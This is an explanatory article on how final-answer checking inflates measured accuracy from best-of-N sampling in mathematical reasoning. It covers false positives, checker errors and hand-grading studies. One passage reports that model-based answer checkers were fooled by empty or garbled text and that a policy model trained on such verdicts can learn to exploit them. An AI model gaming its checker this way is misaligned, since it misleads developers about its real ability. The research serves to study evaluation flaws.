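# How automatic answer checking inflates apparent gains from best-of-N sampling in mathematical reasoning

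## What is best-of-N sampling, and how are its results graded?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model by using more computation when it answers. The language model, called the *policy model*, writes N solutions to the same problem. A second model, called the *reward model*, scores each solution, and the system submits the one with the highest score. Because the policy model chooses its words partly at random, the solutions differ, and one may be correct even if the others are wrong.

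Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied best-of-N sampling to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a fine-tuned GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one that a trained scorer ranked highest. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) still lists best-of-N, alongside tree search methods, as a standard way to use computation at answering time.

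Researchers score best-of-N sampling by counting how many submitted solutions are correct. Usually a program does this by comparing only the final answer with an answer key, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct. Such a solution is called a *false positive*. The more false positives there are, the less trustworthy the best-of-N score is.

### One problem, four solutions

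*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 high-school competition problems. In one counting problem, Tom has one red, one green and one blue marble, plus three identical yellow ones. How many different pairs can he pick? The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of two different colours (choose two colours out of four) and one pair of yellows.

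Take N = 4. The solutions and scores in this table are made up for illustration.

| Sample | Reasoning | Boxed answer | Reward model's score | Answer checker | Human grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats all six marbles as different, C(6, 2) = 15 | 15 | 0.35 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | Counts the six mixed-colour pairs, forgets the yellow pair | 6 | 0.58 | rejects | rejects |
| 3 | Six mixed-colour pairs plus the yellow pair | 7 | 0.81 | accepts | accepts |
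| 4 | "There are six marbles, so six mixed pairs", plus the yellow pair | 7 | 0.86 | accepts | rejects |

Sample 4 has the highest score, so the system submits it. In symbols, with solutions $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a score function $v$, best-of-N submits

$$y^\star = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} v(y_i).$$

The *answer checker* then extracts the final answer, which solutions in the MATH format put inside a LaTeX command that draws a box. It normalises the answer and compares it with the key. Under the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues, 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer, spaces do not matter, units are optional, and the factors of a polynomial may come in any order. Here both answers are 7, so the checker marks the problem as solved.

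But the number of marbles and the number of mixed-colour pairs are both six only by coincidence. With one fewer yellow marble, sample 4's reasoning would give 5 + 1 = 6, while the true answer would still be 7.

Real checkers have more special cases than this one. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of answer formats, describes a special case in the evaluation code of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical language models from 2024. When the answer key is a letter from A to E and the extracted answer is not, the code searches the model's response for a letter.

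### Selecting, grading and reading

In the marble example, the reward model must select a solution without the answer key, because there is no key outside a benchmark. The answer checker uses the key to grade the selected solution but ignores the reasoning. A human grader, if there is one, reads the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The reward model picks its top-ranked solution for each test problem, a program grades it by its final answer, and the paper reports the fraction correct. Human labellers helped train the paper's reward model but had no part in this grading.

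In this field, "verifier" can mean either the reward model that selects an answer or the checker that grades it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, separate *ranking*, which picks the best of several candidates, from *verification*, which accepts or rejects each candidate by itself. In best-of-N, the reward model ranks and the answer checker verifies. They study computer code and use "false positive" to mean a program that passes a thin set of tests but fails a fuller one. Such a program gives wrong outputs, whereas sample 4 gives the right output for a bad reason.

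### Two kinds of reward model

An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole solution. To train it, researchers collect many solutions, label each one by whether its final answer matches the answer key, and teach the model to predict the label. A *process reward model* scores each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained theirs on solutions in which people had marked the first step containing a major mistake (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*).

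Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that using only the last step's score worked best for them. The two rules can give very different results. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95 gets 0.51 under the first rule and 0.95 under the second, because the second leaves out the middle step's low score.

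The answer key also affects the reward model through training. Both Cobbe and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels mark a flawed solution as correct if its answer is right. An outcome reward model thus learns from labels with the same defect as the program that later grades its choices. The labels for a process reward model can have some of this defect too. Snell and colleagues used no human step labels. They had the policy model finish the solution many times from each step, and scored the step by the estimated chance of success.

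### Voting

*Majority voting* selects an answer rather than a particular solution, submitting the answer that appears most often among the N samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as "self-consistency", based on the idea that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 samples per problem and no reward model, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Majority voting does need a program to extract the answers and recognise which are equal, so that their votes can be counted together. For arithmetic problems, the paper's program took the first number after "The answer is".

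*Reward-weighted voting* adds up scores instead of counting heads. If $a_i$ is the answer of solution $y_i$, the two rules are

$$a^\star_{\text{majority}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a), \qquad a^\star_{\text{weighted}} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} v(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = a).$$

In the marble problem, 7 wins the majority vote with two votes, against one each for 15 and 6. It also wins the weighted vote, with 0.81 + 0.86 = 1.67. A human grader still needs a solution to read, and the common convention after weighted voting is to take the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer, which is again sample 4.

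Whether weighted voting beats plain best-of-N seems to depend on the models. Uesato and colleagues gained about one percentage point from it, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) reports that weighted voting beat both best-of-N and majority voting with 8 or more samples on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition.

### Pass@N

*Pass@N* is the share of problems for which the answer checker accepts at least one of N samples as correct. The checker both selects and grades the samples, without a reward model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that one can read the metric as best-of-N with an oracle that already knows the tests.

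On 164 programming problems, one of their models solved 37.7% with a single sample. Choosing from 100 samples by the model's average confidence in its words raised this to 44.5%, while using the tests as an oracle to choose raised it to 77.5%. A user without the tests cannot get that last result. In mathematics, the answer key takes the place of the tests, and Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the share of problems solved this way *coverage*.

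Measuring pass@N by drawing N samples once gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples per problem, count the c that pass, and average this over problems:

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{N}}{\binom{n}{N}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose N of the n samples, and the numerator counts the choices that contain no accepted sample. Their ratio is the chance that none of the N samples is accepted. In the marbles problem, n = 4 and c = 2. With N = 2 there are six pairs, and only the pair of samples 1 and 2 contains no accepted sample, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^N$ gives 0.75, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. If we counted the samples the human grader accepted, c would be 1 and pass@2 would drop to 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

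The formula assumes that the n samples are independent draws from the model for the same problem, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states. It also works best when n is well above N. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, note that researchers often set the two equal to save money. Each problem then contributes either 0 or 1, so the estimate loses the precision that extra samples would provide. Liu and colleagues treat pass@N as a measure of a model's potential, which gives little information about how consistently the model performs.

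### Automatic accuracy, manual accuracy and the rate between them

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the main hand-grading study of best-of-N, uses three quantities. *Automatic accuracy*, A, is the share of problems whose submitted solution the answer checker accepts. *Manual accuracy*, M, is the share of problems whose submitted solution has both the right answer and reasoning that a human grader accepts. The *false positive rate*, φ, is the share of checker-accepted solutions that are false positives.

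Say there are P problems, the checker accepts a of the submitted solutions, and f of those are false positives. Then A = a/P and φ = f/a, and

$$M = \frac{a-f}{P} = \frac{a}{P}\left(1-\frac{f}{a}\right) = A(1-\varphi).$$

Suppose the checker accepts 60 out of 100 solutions, and a human rejects the reasoning in 9 of those 60. Then the share of solutions the checker accepts (A) is 60%, the share of accepted solutions whose reasoning the human rejects (φ) is 15%, and the share of all solutions that pass both checks (M) is 51%.

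Statisticians call φ a false discovery rate, because its denominator is the number of accepted solutions. An ordinary false positive rate divides by all the cases that are really negative. In this example those are the 40 rejected solutions plus the 9 bad ones that were accepted, so the false positive rate is 9/49, or about 18%. The "trace error rate" of Uesato and colleagues has the same denominator as φ, since it measures bad steps only among problems with correct final answers.

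The identity is exact only when the checker classifies every final answer correctly. If it accepts a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*), M is lower than A(1 − φ), because that solution is neither sound nor a false positive. If it rejects a correct answer (a *false rejection*) that was reached by sound reasoning, M is higher than A(1 − φ).

φ also depends on how strict the human grader is. Wang and colleagues count missing essential steps and errors of logic, calculation or concept as faults. They let graders overlook slips that don't affect the answer, and they don't count mistakes that the model itself corrects. A stricter grader would report a higher φ for the same solutions.

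### Why researchers grade only the answer, and what they do with the result

Final-answer grading became standard because it is cheap and consistent and doesn't require a mathematician. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MATH around it. Grading by hand is also rarely practical at the volumes involved. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples for each of 500 test problems just to sort the problems by difficulty, which produced over a million answers to grade. Uesato and colleagues had people grade 200 solutions from each of ten systems, with two graders per solution, and the graders often disagreed. Among one system's solutions with correct answers, 2.1% had a bad step if both graders had to find the error and 22.8% if one was enough.

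Because grading takes little effort, researchers can draw an *inference-scaling curve*, which plots accuracy against the computation spent on answering, measured here by the number of samples, N. In an early example from Cobbe and colleagues, the smaller model's accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly.

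People mostly use these curves to argue that extra sampling can substitute for a larger model. Cobbe and colleagues found that choosing among 100 solutions helped roughly as much as making the model 30 times larger. Snell and colleagues used a more sophisticated search than plain best-of-N and found that a small model could beat one 14 times its size with the same total computation, on problems where the small model already had some success. Extra sampling did very little on the hardest problems. The gains can also be modest. In the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the largest model averages 68.2% over seven benchmarks with one sample, 70.2% with a majority vote over eight, and 70.8% when a reward model picks from eight.

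All of these comparisons plot A on the vertical axis. If a small model with many samples reaches the same A as a large model with one sample, the two are equally good at mathematics only if they also have the same φ.

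## In what ways can an answer checker be wrong, and how often?

An answer checker's verdict can mislead through false positives, such as sample 4 in the marble problem; false acceptances of wrong answers; and false rejections of right ones, such as "seven" where the key has "7". Only the last two are the checker's own mistakes, because its job is to compare answers and a false positive has the right answer. But on hard problems, false positives are by far the most common of the three.

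### How a faulty solution gets the right answer

Wang and colleagues divide false positives into calculation errors, conceptual errors, logical errors and jumps in reasoning, and they print one example of each.

The *calculation error* is the easiest to follow. A problem from MATH writes the cube root of 2 as a continued fraction,

$$\sqrt[3]{2} = a + \cfrac{1}{b + \cfrac{1}{c + \cfrac{1}{d + \cdots}}},$$

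where all the letters are positive integers, and asks for b. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters, starts well. Since ∛2 ≈ 1.26, a is 1, and b is the integer part of 1/(∛2 − 1), which the model correctly rewrites as ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It then puts this sum at 3.31758. The true value is about 3.847. Both numbers have the integer part 3, so the model answers 3 and the checker accepts. If the problem had asked for c, the mistake would have come out. That term is the integer part of one over the remainder, which is 1 for the true remainder (1/0.847 ≈ 1.18) and 3 for the model's (1/0.31758 ≈ 3.15).

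*Conceptual errors* are misreadings of the problem or of a mathematical idea. Another MATH problem defines the superfactorial of n as a tower of powers with n! copies of n!, and asks for the units digit of the superfactorial of 4. Since 4! = 24, the tower should have 24 copies of 24, but the same model uses only four. It then reasons, correctly, that a power of 24 ends in 4 if the exponent is odd and in 6 if the exponent is even. The exponent is even in any tower of two or more 24s, so the units digit is 6 for both the model's tower and the correct one.

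A solution has a *logical error* if it misapplies a theorem, contradicts itself, or relies on an assumption that it never justifies. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. The model assumes that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(½) = −1, which gives f(x) = 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It also checks that this quadratic stays within the limits. That proves 17 is possible, but the model never shows that nothing larger is. The missing argument is short. Solving for the coefficients gives

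$$a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) - 4f(\tfrac12), \qquad b = 4f(\tfrac12) - 3f(0) - f(1), \qquad c = f(0).$$

Each value of f lies between −1 and 1, so |a| and |b| are at most 8, |c| is at most 1, and the total is at most 17.

In a *jump in reasoning*, the solution leaves out essential steps. In one example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers an AIME problem that asks for a remainder after division by 1000. The response has seven steps with headings, which outline deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but none contains a calculation. It then gives the correct answer, 245. A blind guess would be right about once in a thousand tries, so the problem may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have done some of the work without writing it down. *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls such leaps “miracle steps”.

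Most of the false positives that Wang and colleagues counted are logical errors. The counts by kind are probably rough, though, because the kinds overlap. For example, the quadratic solution is missing half of the proof, which another annotator could fairly call a jump in reasoning.

### How common faulty solutions are before selection

A reward model can only choose among the solutions the policy model writes. If it could identify right answers but could not assess the reasoning, the solutions it selected would contain false positives at roughly the same rate as the pool it chose from.

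Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, measured that rate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled eight solutions to each problem in GSM8K, MATH, and two harder collections that include Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They then had people check the reasoning in a random selection of the solutions with right answers.

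The same team had already published similar counts for a wider range of models in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Experts marked the earliest wrong step, or confirmed that there was none, in each of 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three benchmarks.

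| Share of right-answer solutions with faulty reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 5.1% | 11.9% | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| Twelve models (ProcessBench) | 3.5% (7 of 200) | 18.8% (94 of 500) | 32.2% (161 of 500) | 51.8% (259 of 500) |

The rates in both rows rise steeply with difficulty. Before any selection, about half of the solutions that the automatic checker marks correct on Omni-MATH are mathematically sound, compared with nearly all on GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues found that the rate rose with difficulty for every model they tested, and that no model had a notably higher rate than the others.

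The exact figures are less certain. Seven cases out of 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 7%, so the two GSM8K figures are compatible. The MATH figures differ by more than chance in the ProcessBench sample would explain. This may be because Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct specializes in mathematics while ProcessBench includes both specialist and general models, but that explanation fits poorly with the finding that no model stood out. Zhang and colleagues don't give a sample size for their annotation, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from noise in their data.

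Measurements from 2022 are similar for easy problems. Uesato and colleagues reported two bad-step rates for one system on GSM8K, one below both GSM8K figures in the table and one above both.

ProcessBench marks only the earliest error in a solution because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution gets x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Researchers mostly use ProcessBench to test programs that look for errors. A program has to identify the earliest wrong step or classify the solution as sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a program that classifies every solution as sound scores zero. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the same collection and score.

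### Where the line falls

The exception that Wang and colleagues make for minor errors is hard to apply. A false positive reaches the right final answer despite its errors, so the classification depends almost entirely on which errors count as minor. Wang and colleagues count both the cube-root slip and the superfactorial tower as false positives, but a lenient grader could excuse the first because the problem needed only the integer part, and the second because any tower of two or more 24s ends in 6.

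It is even harder to decide whether an omitted step is an error. One argument for counting it is that the written solution is the only evidence. A reader cannot use the AIME response above to check that 245 is right, or to learn how to do the next problem. But mathematicians often omit routine steps, and how much a solution may omit depends on who is reading it. ProcessBench counts a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. That rule covers the AIME and quadratic responses well enough, but it leaves many less clear cases to the annotators, whom Zheng and colleagues also told to rely on their own expertise.

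Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job, but they hesitated over the harder problems until they were given the reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five, until three gave the same verdict. The first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the Omni-MATH solutions that were eventually labeled "sound" and 47.8% of those labeled "faulty", including the ones with wrong answers. Some of that difference arises because annotators who agree that a solution is faulty must also agree on which step is wrong.

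Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution when no three of the five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of all solutions. If they lost the same share of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH, the 500 that remain came from about 714, and 214 are missing. The rate of faulty reasoning among all 714 would then be between 36%, if every missing solution was sound, and 66%, if every one was faulty. The true rate is probably above the 51.8% found in the remaining 500, since annotators agree less readily about faulty solutions, but this is a guess because the missing solutions were never classified.

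The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of model. If automatic accuracy is 60%, the two rates from Uesato and colleagues give a manual accuracy of 58.7% (φ = 2.1%) or 46.3% (φ = 22.8%). This 12-point difference comes entirely from whether one grader or two must object. False positive rates from different studies are therefore safe to compare only if the graders followed similar rules. Comparisons within a study, such as the rise from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, are more reliable.

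### Right answers that the checker rejects

Answer checkers come in two types. A *rule-based* checker applies hand-written rules for when two expressions are equal. A *model-based* checker uses a language model to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested both types on answers to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training datasets. Verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the reference. On a sample of 1,000, they agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

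The table shows the share of correct answers that each checker rejected when grading solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model at the time.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string matching) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% |
| Math-Verify, then a trained model on what it rejects | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

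Huang and colleagues' headline figure is that rule-based checkers reject 14% of right answers, which matches the average for the VERL checker, the crudest of the three. The Qwen-Math checker, which comes from the evaluation code that Wang and colleagues adopted, rejects about 8% on average and only 5% on MATH.

In one of the rejected cases, the key has π/4 and the solution has 45°, which is the same angle. In another, the key gives the number of ways to choose 4 things from n as a binomial coefficient, and the solution writes it out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A person would accept both at a glance, but the rules do not cover them, and covering every such case would take an endless list of rules. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that even Math-Verify, which its team used extensively, can still misjudge unusual formatting or problems with several answers.

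In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for false rejections on a larger scale. They had a smaller DeepSeek model write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems, and graded them with a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. It rejected 226,000 solutions that had an answer in the proper format. Two language models then re-examined these and agreed that 87,000 were right. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that the models had misjudged one.

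The 87,000 correct solutions that the checker rejected are 38.5% of all its rejections. The abstract of *TinyV* presents 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses, but the body of the paper correctly gives it as a share of rejections. The model generated four solutions to each of 250,000 problems, a million in total, so the checker wrongly rejected less than 9% of them. That is in the same range as the results of Huang and colleagues.

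The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key. Next came formatting differences, such as a missing space, and then notation differences, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Among the collection's problems from Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were wrong.

False rejections are also more common for stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected about 8% of the right answers from reasoning models that write long chains of thought, and a much smaller share of those from weaker models. They attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve, whose answers are harder to match. If so, comparing many samples from a small model with one from a large model is slightly unfair to the large model, even before anyone looks at the reasoning.

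### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

Rule-based checkers very rarely accept a wrong answer, because two expressions that match under strict rules are almost certainly equal. Huang and colleagues found that the rate of such errors was zero, to two decimal places, for VERL and Qwen-Math. Among the answers that Math-Verify accepted, between 0.1% (on MATH) and 1.2% (on Skywork-OR1) were wrong.

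Model-based checkers lose some of this safety. When Huang and colleagues used small models alone on Skywork-OR1, 5.9% of the answers that the worst model accepted were wrong. They got better results from a hybrid, in which a model checks only the answers that Math-Verify rejects. These are the hard cases. When a general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters checked them, about one in five of the answers it accepted was wrong, and it missed about 40% of the right ones. A smaller model trained specifically for checking was wrong on about one in ten of the answers it accepted and found 86% of the right ones. Of all the answers this hybrid accepted (last row of the table), between 0.3% and 2% were wrong.

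*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests the rule-based checker Math-Verify and thirteen model-based checkers on 168 cases, and reports that a strong model-based checker becomes important when answers are hard to compare. Both kinds of checker have much less room for error on competition problems with numerical answers.

Huang and colleagues gave model-based checkers empty characters and garbled text in place of an answer. Every checker that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict was easy to fool, while checkers that give only a verdict were notably more resistant. This weakness is serious when the checker's verdicts are used to train the policy model, because the policy model can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. In one such run, the checker's scores rose well above the ones GPT-4o gave to the same answers. The danger is smaller when the checker only grades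 a benchmark, because the policy model can't adapt to the checker and would produce such text only by accident.

### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts any solution that reaches the same wrong answer.

ProcessBench provides indirect evidence of how often answer keys are wrong. Its annotators sometimes found no error in a solution whose final answer disagreed with the key. These cases made up less than 1% of the total, mostly on Olympiad-level problems, and Zheng and colleagues discarded them. Some of the keys were presumably wrong, but in other cases the annotators may have missed an error, or the language model that compared the answers may have marked equivalent answers as different. The figure could also be too low, because the annotators had the reference answers and may have deferred to them. Xu and colleagues mention three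 problems with wrong keys, which their language models found while looking for false rejections, but these examples do not give a rate.

### How the errors move reported accuracy

Let c be the share of submitted solutions with a right final answer, r the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and s the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Automatic accuracy is then

$$A = c(1-r) + (1-c)s.$$

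Suppose that c is 60%, r is 5% and s is zero. Then A is 57%, three points below the true share of right answers. Now suppose that 15% of the right-answer solutions have faulty reasoning, so that 51% of all solutions are sound. Automatic accuracy exceeds the share of sound solutions by six points, because false positives add nine points and false rejections remove three. A checker with fewer false rejections would show a wider gap for the same model.

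A study that has people read only the accepted solutions will miss the sound ones that the checker rejected. Readers would find 85% of the accepted 57% sound, or about 48% overall. Such rejections are probably rare on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and there are few ways to write it.

Under pass@N, false rejections and false acceptances behave quite differently as N grows. Take a problem that the policy model answers correctly with probability p on each try. The chance that the checker accepts at least one right answer among the N samples is

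$$1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-r)\bigr)^N,$$

which approaches 1 as long as p is above zero and r is below 1. On a problem where the model never finds the right answer, the chance that the checker nevertheless accepts something is

$$1 - (1-s)^N,$$

which also approaches 1, unless s is exactly zero. The table uses made-up values: p = 30% and r = 14% for the problem that the model can solve, and s = 0.5% for the one that it cannot.

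| N | Solvable problem: model finds a right answer | Solvable problem: checker accepts a right answer | Unsolvable problem: checker accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 25.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 69.7% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | ~100% | ~100% | 39.4% |

With a few samples, false rejections lower the score by several points and false acceptances have little effect. By N = 16, false rejections have almost no effect, because the model will usually produce a rejected right answer again in a form the checker accepts. But each new sample is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues point out that when a model resamples until a checker accepts, more samples cannot lower the probability that a wrong candidate passes, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computation cannot raise. False positives accumulate in the same way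 under pass@N, and they start from a much higher rate.

The formulas treat each verdict as independent, so they can overstate how much extra samples raise the chance that the checker accepts an answer, whether correct or wrong. A rule-based checker always gives the same answer the same verdict. If the model writes 45° every time and the rules cannot match it to π/4, then r is 1 for that problem and more samples will not help. A wrong key has the same effect. Likewise, more samples lead to a false acceptance only if the model eventually produces a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

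In best-of-N sampling, the checker grades only one submitted solution per problem, however large N is. A checker that rejects 5% of right answers therefore still reduces the number of problems counted as solved by about 5% at N = 256.

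## What did hand grading of best-of-N solutions find?

The ProcessBench counts cover solutions before a reward model has chosen among them. Wang and colleagues hand-graded the selected solutions, with N as high as 256. Automatic and manual accuracy both rose as N grew, but manual accuracy was always lower. More samples therefore produced more sound solutions, though fewer than the automatic scores imply. The study was published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a language processing conference, and its data and code are public.

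### The experiments

The policy models came from two families, both released in 2024. Meta's Llama 3 models are general-purpose and have 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5-Math models specialise in mathematics and have 1.5, 7 or 72 billion.

Wang and colleagues took problems from three sources of increasing difficulty. They drew 100 at random from MATH500, a standard 500-problem test set taken from MATH. They also used all 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and 100 from the part of Omni-MATH whose answers suit a rule-based checker.

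| Experiment | Policy models | Problems | How the submitted solution was chosen | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling curves, whole solutions | Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | AIME | Best-of-N or weighted voting | up to 256 |
| Scaling curves, tree search | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B | MATH | Best-of-N for Llama, weighted voting for Qwen | up to 256 |
| Comparison of models | Two general, two mathematical | AIME | Best-of-N | 256 |
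| Comparison of benchmarks | Qwen 72B | All three sets | Best-of-N | 256 |
| Long-reasoning check | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME | Weighted voting | 64 |

Except in the tree searches, the reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model. Its developers trained it on about 618,000 problems with six solutions each, and labelled each solution by its final answer alone, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. Because the model's scores can be negative, which would make no sense as votes, Wang and colleagues rescaled them for weighted voting so that the top solution to each problem gets one full vote and the bottom one gets zero.

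In a tree search, the policy model writes solutions one step at a time, and scores from a process reward model determine which partial solutions to continue. Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of tree search with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Skywork. One of them, *diverse verifier tree search*, divides the budget of N solutions among independent trees. In each tree, the policy model generates four possible next steps and writes a little way past each one to give the reward model more text to score. The search keeps the highest-scoring step and repeats. Each tree ends with four solutions, so N = 256 takes 64 trees.

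*Monte Carlo tree search* grows a single tree. At each branch it follows the step with the highest value of

$$v + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{parent}}}}{n+1},$$

where v is the current estimate of how promising the step is, P is a prior probability for the step, n is the number of times the search has already taken it, n_parent is the same count for the step before, and c is a constant. The first term favours steps that look good, and the second favours steps that the search has rarely tried. Whenever the search completes a solution, it updates the estimates along the path that led there.

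Human annotators then read the solutions step by step, under the rules described earlier, which forgive minor slips. Wang and colleagues used people because the language models they tried as graders did poorly. They don't report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed. This omission is serious because the two rates from Uesato and colleagues differed widely depending on how many graders had to object. The absolute levels in Wang and colleagues' results are therefore uncertain. Comparisons between their models and benchmarks are safer, as long as the annotators applied the same standard throughout.

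### Accuracy as N grows

Wang and colleagues plot automatic and manual accuracy against N for best-of-N, weighted voting and both tree searches. For each method, both curves generally rise, with a gap between them at every N. They present these results only as charts, without the numerical values.

Some gap between automatic accuracy A and manual accuracy M is expected, because every solution that counts towards M also counts towards A, so the two are equal only if there are no false positives. Knowing whether the false positive rate φ falls as N grows would be more informative. The gap is A − M = Aφ, so if it stays at 6 points while automatic accuracy doubles from 20% to 40%, φ has halved from 30% to 15%. Wang and colleagues conclude that extra sampling does not effectively reduce false positives. Their curves show that false positives remain at N = 256, but a gap can persist whether the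 rate rises, falls or stays the same.

Exact figures are available for one best-of-256 run, by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AIME. Automatic accuracy was 27.8% and the false positive rate was 16.0%. There were 90 problems, so the checker accepted 25 solutions and the annotators rejected 4 of them. Manual accuracy was therefore 21 out of 90, or 23.3%, about 4.5 points lower. With only 25 accepted solutions, the result is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

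Some tree-search solutions still contained faulty reasoning even though a reward model scored every step, which is a little more surprising than the other results. It is hard to tell whether scoring every step helped at all, because the tree searches used smaller models and easier problems than the whole-solution experiments. A fair test would have run both on the same problems with the same policy model. Wang and colleagues also note that they tested only parallel sampling, not methods in which a model revises its earlier attempts.

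### General and mathematical models

On AIME with N = 256, the general models had higher false positive rates than the mathematical ones, regardless of which had higher automatic accuracy. Even the smallest Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is more than 40 times its size. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the general models making more logical errors and skipping more steps on hard problems.

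If the finding holds, ranking models by automatic accuracy on hard problems is unfair to specialised models.

But the samples are small, and Wang and colleagues call the difference significant without reporting a statistical test. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had 4 false positives among 25 accepted solutions. Another model with 25 accepted solutions would differ significantly from it only with at least 12 false positives (48%), by Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. Pooling the two models of each type would make a smaller difference detectable.

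The finding is also hard to reconcile with ProcessBench, where no model stood out. The reward model may explain the discrepancy. ProcessBench measured solutions before selection, while Wang and colleagues measured them after a reward model had selected them. That reward model was trained on solutions sampled from Qwen2.5-Math, so it may be better at judging Qwen's solutions than Llama's. If so, part of the difference between the two models comes from the pairing of policy model and reward model, and a reward model trained on Llama's solutions might shrink it.

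Another possible explanation is that ProcessBench leaves out solutions its annotators could not agree on, and responses that skip steps may well be overrepresented among those. Hand-grading a random accepted solution from each model, alongside the one the reward model selected, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Harder problems and longer solutions

Wang and colleagues compared benchmarks using the same policy model (Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct), reward model and N. The false positive rate rose from MATH to AIME to Omni-MATH. These rates also appear only in a chart, but the direction matches both sets of counts from before selection. This is probably the study's most secure result, since different teams of annotators found the same pattern.

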